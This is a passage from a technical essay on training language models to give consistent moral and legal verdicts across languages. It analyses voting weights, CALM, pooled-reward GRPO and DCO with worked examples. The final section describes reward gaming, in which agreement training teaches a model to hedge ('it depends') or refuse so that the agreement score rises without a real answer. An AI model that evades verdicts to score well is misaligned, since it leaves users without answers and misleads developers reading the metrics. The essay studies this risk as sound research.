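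The weights are also sensitive to errors in the measured accuracies. On 200 labelled questions, a language that scores 55% could plausibly have a true accuracy between 48% and 62%, so its weight could be between −0.08 and 0.49. The correct combined weight of five such languages could therefore be zero or enough to overrule English. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that no single rule is best when the developer has to estimate the accuracies from data. A language that gets every test question right would get an infinite weight, which the developer can prevent by adding one to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones before calculating.

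Shared errors cause a larger problem. Suppose the five weaker languages are right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Their weights add up to 2.03, which outweighs English at 1.39, although together they should count as a single vote with a weight of 0.41. The combined verdict is then right 60% of the time, while English alone is right 80% of the time. A developer with enough labelled questions can avoid this double counting by fitting all the weights together with logistic regression, which finds the weighted combination of votes that best predicts the right verdict.

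Adding "no verdict" as a third option changes the weights again. If wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong options, the weight becomes $\log(2p/(1-p))$, which is 2.08 for English and 0.89 for each of the others. Three of the weaker languages can then outvote English. But when wrong votes concentrate on one option, as they often do, the two-option weights are more accurate.

### What factual tests do to moral votes

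Developers can easily measure accuracy on translated general-knowledge exams, but those scores are a poor basis for weighting moral votes. If the 80% and 55% in the example came from such an exam, English would decide every moral verdict because the model knows more chemistry and history in English.

The log-odds formula needs the probability that a moral verdict is right by some chosen standard, such as the judgement of a named group of people. If English matched that standard only 60% of the time, its weight should be 0.41 rather than 1.39, and any three of the other languages could overrule it. An exam score doesn't measure this probability. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with responses to the World Values Survey, and found that better ability in a language did not reliably bring a model closer to local values. The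 match improved clearly with ability in Portuguese, but other languages showed no consistent pattern.

Weighting by exam scores can also make the verdicts harsher, because it favours English, and most of Li and colleagues' models blamed people more in English than in Chinese. The exam doesn't test whether the harsher verdicts are right.

Even human moral judgements don't supply the right weights if each language has its own standard. Farid and colleagues' scores, for example, measure how well a model predicts each community's judgements. Using them as weights in a single vote would give the best-predicted community the most influence over the answer for the others.

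Exam scores are more useful for deciding which languages to examine further. A model that does badly in a language may have misread the question, which is a good reason to check how well it understands the language before counting its answers in that language.

### Strength parameters for English and Swahili

A developer can also build the weights into training. Liu and colleagues train a model so that its answers in two languages move towards each other, and two strength parameters control how far each side moves. For English and Swahili, training aims at these distributions:

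$$\pi_{\text{En}}(y) \propto \rho_{\text{En}}(y)\,\rho_{\text{Sw}}(y)^{\beta_1} \qquad \pi_{\text{Sw}}(y) \propto \rho_{\text{Sw}}(y)\,\rho_{\text{En}}(y)^{\beta_2}$$

$\rho$ is the original model's probability of verdict $y$ in each language, $\pi$ is the target, and $\propto$ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The parameter $\beta_1$ sets how strongly Swahili influences English, and $\beta_2$ sets how strongly English influences Swahili. In the English and Swahili experiments, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ always multiply to one, so increasing one decreases the other.

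Suppose the model gives "not permitted" 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili, and "permitted" otherwise.

| Strengths ($\beta_1$, $\beta_2$) | "Not permitted" in English | "Not permitted" in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% |
| 1 and 1 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 and 10 | 79.3% | 99.9999% |
| 10 and 0.1 | 6.5% | 43.4% |

The third row uses English as the anchor. The starting odds for "not permitted" are 4 to 1 in English and 2 to 3 in Swahili. The new English odds are $4 \times (2/3)^{0.1}$, about 3.8 to 1, which is almost unchanged. The new Swahili odds are $(2/3) \times 4^{10}$, about 699,000 to 1.

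The Swahili answers therefore end up far more certain than the English answers ever were. An English speaker asking the question repeatedly would still get "permitted" about one time in five, while a Swahili speaker would almost never get it. Liu and colleagues' definition still counts the two distributions as perfectly consistent, because it allows one to be a sharper version of the other. A measure based on the most common verdict would also miss the difference.

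A trained model won't necessarily reach these targets. Liu and colleagues tested three settings on translated general-knowledge questions with four options. They measured agreement with RankC, which compares how the model ranks the options in the two languages and gives the most weight to the top places. Random rankings would score about 38.

| Setting | Agreement (49.4 before) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
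|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili as anchor | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| English as anchor | 56.6 | Roughly unchanged | +4.2 points |

Agreement rose under all three settings, and rose most under the one that harmed English most. A developer who chose the strengths by agreement alone would have picked the worst setting. On factual questions, the developer can catch this mistake by checking answers against the labels, but contested moral questions usually have nothing to check against.

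Yoruba showed the same pattern with larger losses. Equal strengths lowered accuracy by 15.9 points in English and 1.2 in Yoruba, while agreement rose from 45.7 to 57.2. Using English as the anchor raised agreement only to 51.7, but it also raised accuracy by 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Yoruba.

Liu and colleagues found that with English as the anchor, 54.2% of the Swahili answers changed, for a net gain of 4.2 points. Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. In English, 18.7% of answers changed even though the strengths were meant to prevent this, probably because the two languages share model weights, so training one affects the other.

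An appendix on practical use recommends anchoring on the language with the best quality and the highest priority. The experiments used English, but according to the appendix, the anchor could be French or any other language the model knows well. Equal strengths suit languages of similar quality, or cases where policy requires each side to give way equally. The appendix also recommends choosing the strengths on a small validation set and watching the share of answers that change. If answers change a lot in the language that should stay stable, or barely change in the other, the developer should lower $\beta_1$, which automatically raises $\beta_2$.

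This advice is sound for factual questions. It is harder to follow for moral ones, because a validation set needs agreed answers and "quality" has no agreed measure. That leaves only priority as a criterion, and choosing which language has priority means deciding whose judgements the others should adopt. A legal question about a named country is easier, since the language of its statutes is often a natural anchor if the model reads it well.

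### Drop or keep the languages a model barely reads

The log-odds formula drops any language in which the model is guessing. Liu and colleagues similarly left Swahili and Yoruba out of their main experiment with 12 languages because most of their models scored at chance in them. They warn that near-random answers can corrupt the majority verdicts that methods like *CALM* train on. Gao and colleagues found that voting accuracy on hard science questions fell as they added languages, and that voting across randomly chosen languages did worse than voting on repeated answers in English.

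The evidence that Swahili and Yoruba lower accuracy is weaker than it looks. In the 12-language experiment, *CALM* lowered accuracy outside English in three of five models, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues think noisy votes from low-resource languages explain this, but those votes did not include Swahili or Yoruba.

The main objection to dropping languages is that it also removes their speakers' norms. The languages that fail are the ones with little text online, so the same people are excluded each time, and the trained model then gives them verdicts selected using other languages. Liu and colleagues caution that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures. Exam scores may also be too strict a test, because a model that fails college-level questions in Swahili might still follow a simple story about a family quarrel.

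However, a vote from a language the model can't read doesn't represent that language's speakers. If the model's Swahili verdicts are random, they contradict Swahili speakers' norms as often as they support them. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment* makes a related point, that a model's weakness in a language can distort what its answers in that language suggest about a culture.

Both sides can accept that purely random answers should get no weight. They disagree about whether answers in a language the model handles poorly also reflect some of the norms of that language's speakers, which a developer can test. Until the results are in, the developer can reasonably give the language no weight but keep collecting and recording answers in it, so that any real difference can still be found.

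### Tell poor comprehension from a different norm

The first test is a set of control questions whose answers don't depend on whose values are applied. Some should be about facts in the dilemma, such as who demanded the paternity test. Others should be moral questions on which people agree nearly everywhere, written in the same style as the real ones. If the model gets these wrong in a language, either it has trouble understanding that language or there is a fault in the prompt or the software.

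Fu and Liu's study works like a large set of control questions, because no local norm could explain a verdict of "incorrect" on its reference answers. With 40 yes/no controls, a model that guesses will get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. A pass mark of 36 is safer than 27, though, because a model that gets 27 right still fails about a third of the questions.

Elhady and colleagues had a mid-sized Qwen model solve maths problems in English, and it got 78.6% right. When it first had to translate the Swahili versions into English, it got 11.4% right. The model was reasoning in English both times, so most of the loss must have come from reading the Swahili. A larger version of the model scored 84.2% and 41.4% on the same two tasks.

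A developer can do the same with a dilemma by having the model translate the Swahili story back into English and comparing the result with the English original. If the story has changed, a bilingual person or a different translator should check the Swahili text, because the mistake may be in the first translation rather than in the model's reading. Translating the model's explanation into English can also reveal a misreading.

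If the model reads the story correctly, the developer can next rephrase the question in Swahili and see whether the verdict holds. Then the developer can check which language gets harsher verdicts over many dilemmas. Suppose the English and Swahili verdicts differ on 30 of them. Random errors would often split about evenly, with the Swahili verdict harsher on roughly 15 and more lenient on the rest. If the Swahili verdict is more lenient on 26, the difference is systematic.

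A difference in verdicts between languages might still not reflect a norm, since shorter reasoning in one language can also shift the verdicts, as it may have done in Li and colleagues' Chinese results. Another check is to ask in English but set the story in, for example, a Tanzanian family. If the verdict shifts the same way it did in Swahili, the model probably associates that verdict with the place, although the association may be a stereotype. Only the judgements of people who live there can settle whether the norm is real.

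| Test result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The language fails the control questions | The model can't read it well enough | Give it no weight, and use a separate translator for its users |
| The verdict changes with the translation or the phrasing | Wording | Fix the translation and ask again |
| The verdict is steady, but the differences have no pattern | Errors on individual stories | Keep the language and estimate its weight from labels |
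| The differences run one way and local people disagree with them | A bias in the model | Do not treat the verdict as a norm |
| The differences run one way and local people agree with them | A different norm | Take the question out of the vote |

No weight is right in the last case, because a small weight would let the other languages override the norm and a large one would impose the norm on everybody else.

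## Train a model towards cross-lingual agreement

Researchers have developed three main methods for training a model to give similar verdicts in every language, and the methods handle disagreement between languages very differently. We can compare them using the model from the strength-parameter example, which answers "not permitted" 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili, and "permitted" otherwise. The published tests use exam questions, facts and school maths, where researchers can check against an answer key whether training helped.

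### Train on the majority answer

CALM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, has four steps.

1. Translate each question into the other languages and sample several answers in each, with an explanation before every answer.
2. Count all the samples together and take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Pair the samples that gave this answer with the samples that gave a different one, and translate the winning sample of each pair into the language of the losing one.
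4. Train the model to prefer the winner of each pair, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Suppose the developer draws ten samples in each language of the example, and "not permitted" wins 12 to 8. Pairing every winning sample with every losing one gives 96 pairs. In 72 of them the losing sample is in Swahili, because six of the eight losing samples are.

For each pair, DPO minimises this loss:

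$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid q)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_w$ is the winning answer and $a_l$ is the losing one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. Each fraction measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a constant the developer sets.

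The loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and falls as the model raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a common choice, a hundredfold increase in this ratio lowers the loss to 0.49, and a ten-thousandfold increase lowers it to 0.34. The loss never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it by increasing the ratio further. If the answers were bare verdicts, a hundredfold increase would raise the probability of "not permitted" in Swahili from 40% to 98.5%. A pair also has the same loss whether its verdict won by 12 to 8 or by 19 to 1, so the model can't learn from the training data that a vote was close.

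Wang and colleagues' main tests cover medical exam questions and X-CSQA, a commonsense test in six languages. On X-CSQA, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese and from 73.1% to 74.1% in English. The six-language average rose from about 58.8% to 62.7%. On the medical questions, the model reached 61.5% with preference training and 59.8% when trained to imitate the majority answers.

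Many of the majority answers were wrong, so Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs whose winning answer matched the answer key. On the medical questions, Llama then scored 62.5% in English and 59.3% in Chinese, slightly below the 63.5% and 59.5% it reached with the errors left in. The researchers suggest that a wrong winning answer often still shows a better grasp of the question than the losing one. The filtered set was also smaller, which may explain part of the result.

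This tolerance for errors probably won't carry over to verdicts. In a test with five options, a mistaken pseudo-label often ranks one wrong answer above another, which teaches the model nothing about the right one. When the only options are "permitted" and "not permitted", a mistaken pseudo-label always ranks the wrong answer above the right one, so every mistake trains the model against the right answer.

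### Reward an answer for its share of the pool

Elhady and colleagues (June 2026) replaced the winning answer with a reward based on the pooled answer distribution. Their model answers each maths question 32 times in each of ten languages. Software extracts the final numbers, works out what share of all 320 answers gave each number, and rewards every answer with the logarithm of its number's share:

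$$R(y) = \log \hat{q}(y), \qquad \hat{q}(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \hat{p}(y \mid k)$$

Here $\hat{p}(y \mid k)$ is the share of answer $y$ in language $k$, and $L$ is the number of languages. In the example, the pool is 60% "not permitted" and 40% "permitted", so the reward is $\log 0.6$ (about −0.51) for answering "not permitted" and $\log 0.4$ (about −0.92) for answering "permitted".

One might expect this reward to bring each language to the 60/40 split of the pool, and Elhady and colleagues describe it as matching each language to the combined distribution. But the average reward for a language that says "not permitted" with probability $p$ is

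$$p\log 0.6 + (1-p)\log 0.4 \approx -0.92 + 0.41p$$

The average score rises linearly with $p$, so a language scores best by always answering "not permitted", the leading verdict. It would then average −0.51, compared with −0.67 if it copied the pool exactly.

The reason is that the reward measures cross-entropy, which is the sum of two quantities:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution $p$ is from $q$. Minimising it alone would bring each language's answers to 60/40. The first term is the entropy of the language's own answers, so the reward also penalises any spread in the verdicts.

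The pool changes as the model trains. If training raises "not permitted" to 90% in English and 60% in Swahili, the pool becomes 75/25, and the gap between the two rewards grows from 0.41 to 1.10. Each round of training therefore favours the leading verdict more strongly than the one before. Elhady and colleagues report that the entropy of their models' answers fell steadily during training. If the leading answer is a hedge, training makes the hedge more common in the same way.

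The method penalises the model for drifting from its original version, but with a weight of only 0.001, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit the drift. If the weight were 1 and the pool stayed at 60/40, English would settle at 85.7% "not permitted" and Swahili at 50%.

The second detail is the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same prompt. In its usual form, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. With only two verdicts, this division cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so a pool split 51 to 49 would push the model as hard as one split 90 to 10.

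In maths, this behaviour is mostly useful, because only one number is right and wrong numbers tend to scatter. The results on MGSM, the translated school maths problems, were strong:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Average accuracy before | After training on the pooled reward | After a rival method, S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.1% | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 59.3% | 55.9% |
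| 14 billion | 55.2% | 76.9% | 75.6% |

S1 trains the model on longer worked solutions in English, after which the model tends to reason in English even when the question is in another language. On the largest model, the pooled reward beat S1 by only 1.3 points, although S1's answers were much longer. The 21.7-point gain therefore shows that the original model had a lot of room to improve, and S1 achieved most of that gain without training for agreement. Some languages got worse, including English in the smallest model, which fell from 52.4% to 50.3%, or about five of MGSM's 250 English problems.

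### Set a target and penalise drift

Penalised consistency optimisation, from Liu and colleagues, uses a drift penalty large enough to matter. For the English side of the example, it minimises

$$\underbrace{\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{En}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{En}})}_{\text{drift from the original}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta_1 \sum_y \pi_{\text{En}}(y)\log \rho_{\text{Sw}}(y)}_{\text{reward for agreeing with Swahili}}$$

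$\rho$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the model in training. Strictly, $\rho_{\text{Sw}}$ is the distribution of answers we get by translating the English question into Swahili, letting the original model answer, and translating the answer back into English. With a fixed set of verdicts and a perfect translator, this is the same as the original model's distribution over verdicts in Swahili. The Swahili side has the same form with the languages swapped.

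Moving English toward Swahili lowers one part of the total but raises the other, the drift from the original. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 1. If English stays at 80% "not permitted", the drift is zero and the total is 0.835. If English moves to 100%, it drifts from the original and also moves away from Swahili, so the total rises to 1.139. The total is lowest, at 0.821, when English is at 72.7%.

Up to a constant, the whole expression equals the KL divergence between $\pi_{\text{En}}$ and the target distribution from the strength-parameter study, which is proportional to $\rho_{\text{En}}(y)\,\rho_{\text{Sw}}(y)^{\beta_1}$. KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the target distribution is the exact optimum. In the example, "not permitted" gets $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ and "permitted" gets $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, which normalize to 0.73 and 0.27. The Swahili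 calculation multiplies the same numbers, so both languages have the same split.

Liu and colleagues call this a weighted geometric mean, but with both strengths at 1 it is a product. An ordinary geometric mean would take the square root of each product before normalizing and give 62/38. The difference grows with the number of languages because their formula multiplies all the distributions together. If 12 languages each lean 60/40 and every strength is 1, the target is 99.2% for the leading verdict, while an ordinary geometric mean would stay at 60/40. Multiplying the odds would be right if the 12 languages provided independent evidence, but the measured error correlations suggest that they provide only as much as a few independent languages would. A developer who trains on many languages should therefore lower the strengths.

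Multiplying the probabilities also gives less influence to languages in which the model is uncertain. If the English answers were split 80/20 and the Swahili answers 50/50, the product would stay at 80/20, whereas pooling would give 65/35. Liu and colleagues credit this effect for much of the accuracy gain. On general-knowledge questions, the ideal product they calculated for Qwen 2.5 14B scored 77.0%, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English, its best language.

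The effect is harmful when the model is confidently wrong in one language. If it can't follow the story in Hindi and answers "permitted" 99% of the time, combining Hindi with the English 80/20 gives about 96% "permitted". So the control questions that detect poor comprehension matter even more here than in a vote, where Hindi counts as only one vote however confident the model is.

Minimising the penalised objective directly is expensive because the model has to produce fresh answers at every step. Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) avoids this by calculating the target in advance. For each question and candidate answer, software looks up the original model's probabilities in both languages and adds their logarithms. It then trains the model's raw score for that answer to match the sum:

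$$\left|\, z_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{En}}) - \log\rho_{\text{En}}(y) - \beta_1\log\rho_{\text{Sw}}(y) \,\right|$$

In the example, the target scores are −1.14 for "not permitted" and −2.12 for "permitted". Turning those scores back into probabilities gives 0.73 and 0.27 again. The original model stays frozen, so the target doesn't shift as the trained model changes, unlike the pooled reward.

### What training does to a split question

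The three methods leave the example model in two very different places.

| Method | "Not permitted" after training, English and Swahili | Average accuracy if "not permitted" is right | If "permitted" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% and 40% | 60% | 40% |
| CALM | Heads towards 100% in both | Heads towards 100% | Heads towards 0% |
| Pooled log reward | Heads towards 100% in both | Heads towards 100% | Heads towards 0% |
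| DCO, equal strengths | 72.7% in both | 72.7% | 27.3% |

Each method gains as much when the leading verdict is right as it loses when that verdict is wrong. Training on questions like this one, where the languages disagree, therefore helps only if the leading verdict is right on more than half of them.

The majority answer across languages can be accurate overall but wrong on most of the questions where training changes the model's answers. Suppose the languages agree on 800 of 1,000 legal questions and split on the other 200. If the majority is right on 760 of the first group and 90 of the second, it is 85% accurate overall. But training changes answers mainly on the split questions, where the majority is right only 45% of the time. A developer who can afford a few hundred lawyer-checked labels should use most of them on split questions.

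DCO assumes the least, but it leaves users with inconsistent answers. In the example, one English run and one Swahili run match 44% of the time before training and 60% after DCO, because each run still draws from a 73/27 split. For a fixed legal question, a developer would want one answer and could get it by running the trained model at temperature zero. When the model has good reason to be unsure, keeping the uncertainty is better than training it away.

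### RankC and the comparison with CALM

RankC, the agreement score that Liu and colleagues use, compares rankings because raw probabilities can differ between languages even when the answers don't. In their example, Gemma 3 12B gave "Paris" a 90% probability as the capital of France in English and 13% in German, although "Paris" is correct in both.

RankC sorts the $M$ candidates from most to least likely in each language. P@$j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two lists have in common, and the score is a weighted average of these shares:

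$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \cdot \text{P@}j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

With four options, the top place has 64% of the weight and the last has 3%. Suppose there are three verdicts, and English ranks them "not permitted", "permitted", "no verdict", while Swahili swaps the first two. P@1 is 0 because the top verdicts differ, but P@2 and P@3 are both 1, so RankC is about 0.33. If Swahili instead puts "permitted" first and "not permitted" last, RankC falls to 0.21.

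With only two possible verdicts, RankC is 1 if the top verdicts match and 0.27 if they don't. In the running example, DCO would raise RankC from 0.27 to 1, even though separate runs in the two languages would still disagree 40% of the time. RankC therefore overstates how consistent two-option verdicts will look to users, so a developer should also report how often sampled answers in the two languages match.

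The main comparison used MMMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Liu and colleagues trained five models on 12 of those languages together. The scores below are RankC multiplied by 100, and the last four columns show changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | RankC before | CALM | DCO | English accuracy, CALM | English accuracy, DCO | Other languages, CALM | Other languages, DCO |
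|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.6 | +4.2 | +10.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | +3.0 | +6.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1 | +0.3 | +2.7 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 72.2 | +1.4 | +5.3 | −2.2 | +0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | +3.0 | +9.4 | −2.2 | +7.5 | −5.0 | +7.6 |

CALM raised agreement in all five models but lowered accuracy in three of them. These losses are several times larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.5 points in English and 0.2 elsewhere.

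Losing confidence information is a more likely cause than noise from low-resource languages. A majority vote counts a 51% guess as a full vote, whereas the product of probabilities gives it almost no influence. The comparison may also understate CALM's performance, since the team behind a rival method ran the comparison, and Wang and colleagues saw gains in their own tests with fewer languages.

When Liu and colleagues used DPO with the correct answers as the preferred answers, accuracy rose more than with DCO in all five models, both in English and in other languages. DCO, which uses no labels, came close to DPO on cross-lingual agreement for most of the models and beat it on Aya-Expanse.

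DCO's gains also depended on the kind of question. In separate tests that paired English with one other language at a time, gains were largest on BMLAMA, a set of simple facts such as which country Berlin is the capital of, where accuracy outside English rose by 12 to 18 points. On commonsense questions, it rose by 1 to 5 points, and English accuracy fell by 2.5 points in one model. This fits the idea that agreement training mainly moves knowledge between languages. If a model knows in English that Berlin is in Germany, training can help it give the same answer in Yoruba. It is less clear what would move between languages on a moral question, where the two sides may agree on every fact but weigh them differently.

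### Match the English answer

Several methods reward the model for agreeing with its own answer in an anchor language, without pooling answers. *Align to the Pivot* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses English as the anchor, which it calls the pivot. In the first stage, the model learns to translate each question into English before answering it in the original language. In the second, the model also answers its English translation separately. The reward is 1 if the two answers match, 0.1 if they don't and 0 for an answer in the wrong format, with a small penalty for drift.

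On MGSM, Mistral 7B's average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 52.5%, and Llama 3 8B's from 57.8% to 66.9%. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which took Mistral to 46.5% and Llama to 64.7%. That stage is supervised, because the researchers had filtered its worked solutions for correct answers. The agreement reward added the remaining 6.0 points for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama.

Rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, though. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, Mistral scored 52.4%. Agreement works as a reward because wrong answers in maths rarely coincide, so a match is good evidence that both answers are right. Zhao and colleagues found that answers in other languages matched the English one 82% to 98% of the time when the English answer was right, and only 12% to 35% when it was wrong.

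Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness when there are only two possible verdicts, because two wrong answers always match. In the running example, a Swahili answer of "not permitted" would receive an average reward of 0.82, and "permitted" would receive 0.28. Training would push the Swahili answers towards 100% "not permitted", even though the English answers give that verdict only 80% of the time. This would happen whether or not the English verdict was right.

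Other English-based methods compare the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Think Natively* (2025) also rewards a model when the intermediate results in its reasoning overlap with those in its English reasoning, as judged by another language model. In maths, these results are numbers that should match. On a moral question, the same reward would train the model to raise the same considerations in its Hindi explanation as in its English one. A developer trying to tell whether a Hindi verdict reflected a misreading or a different norm would then find the English argument restated in Hindi.

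*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid using bad English answers as references. The model writes 30 responses to each English prompt, and software picks the one that agrees most with the others as the reference. In each other language, the response closest to this reference becomes the preferred response for DPO, and the furthest becomes the rejected one.

Their method also covers open-ended requests with no fixed answer, which makes it the easiest of these methods to apply to moral advice. For these requests, software converts each response into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning, then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This measure can rate two answers about the brick as similar because both weigh protest, damage and the empty office, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Extracting the verdicts first and comparing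 those would be safer.

### Agreement training on normative questions

No published study appears to have trained a model towards cross-lingual agreement on moral or legal verdicts and then checked those verdicts against an outside standard. Wang, Elhady, Resck and their colleagues all trained models on other kinds of questions. Even Resck's cultural questions are about what people do rather than what is right.

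The most closely related work trains models to refuse harmful requests in every language. Whether to help somebody make a weapon is a normative question, though the developer's policy usually determines the answer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to the label-free methods. It trains a model on the model's own responses to XSafety, a set of 2,800 safety prompts that professional translators proofread in ten languages, without outside supervision of those responses.

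Other safety methods depend on an anchor or labels. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) translates harmful requests and their correct responses from a high-resource language into weaker ones and trains on both, so someone must first decide which responses are correct. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes MPO, which narrows the difference in reward patterns between languages such as English and low-resource ones. The same paper warns that translating a request into English can lose its harmful intent.

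Training a model to refuse consistently across languages is an imperfect guide to training it to give consistent moral verdicts. Most prompts have one right answer under a refusal policy because a company wrote the policy, and the model can give the same refusal in every language. To reach a moral verdict, the model has to read the story, weigh it and choose a side. A model could learn to refuse the same prompts in ten languages and still judge the paternity-test dilemma differently in each.

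In law, the closest study uses questions with known answers. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) trained small language models on the text of Germany's road traffic regulations and some English question-and-answer pairs, then tested them on other English questions. In the best case, a model's score rose from 0.34 to 0.84 out of 1. Three other models transferred poorly, and at least one got worse, until they were trained further on the task itself. Legal knowledge can therefore transfer between languages, but unevenly. The training did not use agreement between languages.

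The moral studies measure disagreement without trying to remove it. Farid and colleagues treat the differences between languages as patterns in the model's behaviour and say they don't use their results to rank languages or moral systems, so those results give no reason to treat the majority verdict as right. Li and colleagues cite research in which bilingual people also judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often giving more weight to consequences. Training a model towards the majority verdict could correct a similar effect or spread it, depending on which languages are in the pool.

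### How far training spreads

Agreement training also changes answers to questions outside the training set. Liu and colleagues used DCO to train Qwen 2.5 14B on 390 questions, all from high school microeconomics, and RankC rose by about 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of maths. Elhady and colleagues trained only on school maths and saw gains of up to 4.7 points on hard science questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model also improved by up to 18.2 points in languages it hadn't trained on.

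This spread is useful for factual questions, but for normative ones it means that a developer may not be able to confine the training to questions that should have one answer. Agreement training on German tenancy law might also make a model's verdicts on divorce or euthanasia more uniform across languages. Nobody seems to have tested this, and evidence from safety training suggests that the spread has limits. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to refuse in English alone did not make them safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

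A researcher could test directly whether training for cross-lingual agreement improves a model's legal answers without changing its moral verdicts. The researcher would train with CALM, the pooled reward and DCO on some of the legal issues in *CrossLex* and test on the rest, reporting accuracy separately for questions that the original model answered differently in different languages. Before and after training, the researcher would also ask the model a set of contested moral questions in every language. If the legal answers improved and the moral verdicts did not change, a developer could train on fixed questions with some confidence. If the moral verdicts also converged, the training would have changed the model's answers to questions that nobody had meant to train it on.

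## Check that agreement does not come from hedging or refusal

A model can reach perfect agreement across languages by never answering the question. If it replies "it depends" to the paternity-test dilemma in every language, without saying on what, its answers match for every pair of languages and the vote is unanimous. Training for agreement can therefore teach a model to avoid verdicts, and a developer who watches only the agreement rate will think the training worked.

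### How evasion earns the highest reward

Under the pooled reward that Elhady and colleagues use, each answer earns the logarithm of its share of the pool. If every answer is "it depends", that share is 1 and the reward is $\log 1 = 0$. The logarithm of a share is never above zero, so no model can do better. A model whose committed verdicts split 60/40 earns on average

$$0.6\log 0.6 + 0.4\log 0.4 \approx -0.67$$

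A unanimous "not permitted" would also earn 0, so the reward doesn't favour hedges as such. It favours whichever answer the languages already share, and when they disagree about the verdict, that is often the hedge. Suppose a model answers one question like this:

| | Not permitted | Permitted | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Swahili | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Pool | 30% | 30% | 40% |
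| Reward | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.92 |

The hedge has the largest share of the pooled answers, even though it isn't the most common answer in either language. Training therefore makes it more common in both, until the model always hedges on a question to which it used to give a verdict 60% of the time.

Elhady and colleagues tried two other versions of the reward, and both have the same weakness. One scores the answers in each language against the model's answers in that language. The other scores them against the English answers, and counts any answer that never appears in English as 1% of the English answers. If the model always hedges in English, a hedge in Swahili gets a reward of 0 and a verdict gets $\log 0.01$, about −4.6.

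The reward for a refusal depends on the software. If the software counts refusals as an answer, they behave like hedges. If it leaves them out of the pool and gives them a neutral score of zero, a refusal gets the highest possible reward even when the answers in other languages contain verdicts. Developers should give refusals the lowest reward the software uses.

Voting has the same problem. When seven languages split four to three, 9 of the 21 language pairs match, an agreement rate of 43%. If the model refuses in all seven and the software counts refusals as votes, all 21 pairs match and "refused" wins unanimously, which passes any threshold. Resck and colleagues' rule that an invalid answer matches nothing solves this for refusals, but not for "it depends" if the software accepts that as a valid option.

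Kappa doesn't reliably catch evasion either. If a model hedges on every question, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 100%, so kappa is undefined. But if it hedges on all the hard questions and gives matching verdicts on all the easy ones, kappa is 1.

### Why normative questions are more exposed than arithmetic

A model rewarded for agreement in maths could earn the highest reward by answering "7" to every problem. But models almost never answer this way to begin with, and training can reinforce only the answers a model produces. Researchers would also see accuracy collapse, because they check the results against an answer key.

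Neither safeguard works well for moral and legal questions. A model that has learned to be careful about moral topics may already hedge on many of them, and training can then reinforce those hedges. Contested questions have no answer key to check a hedge against, and a grader who would mark "it depends" wrong on a maths problem may find it thoughtful when the question is about a family quarrel. Developers can't simply ban hedging, because "no verdict" is the right answer on an unsettled point of law.

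"It depends on your values and the circumstances" is an empty hedge, but "The parents may ask for a test, but they shouldn't make their help conditional on it unless their son doubts that he is the father" is a useful conditional answer because it specifies which fact would change the verdict and how.

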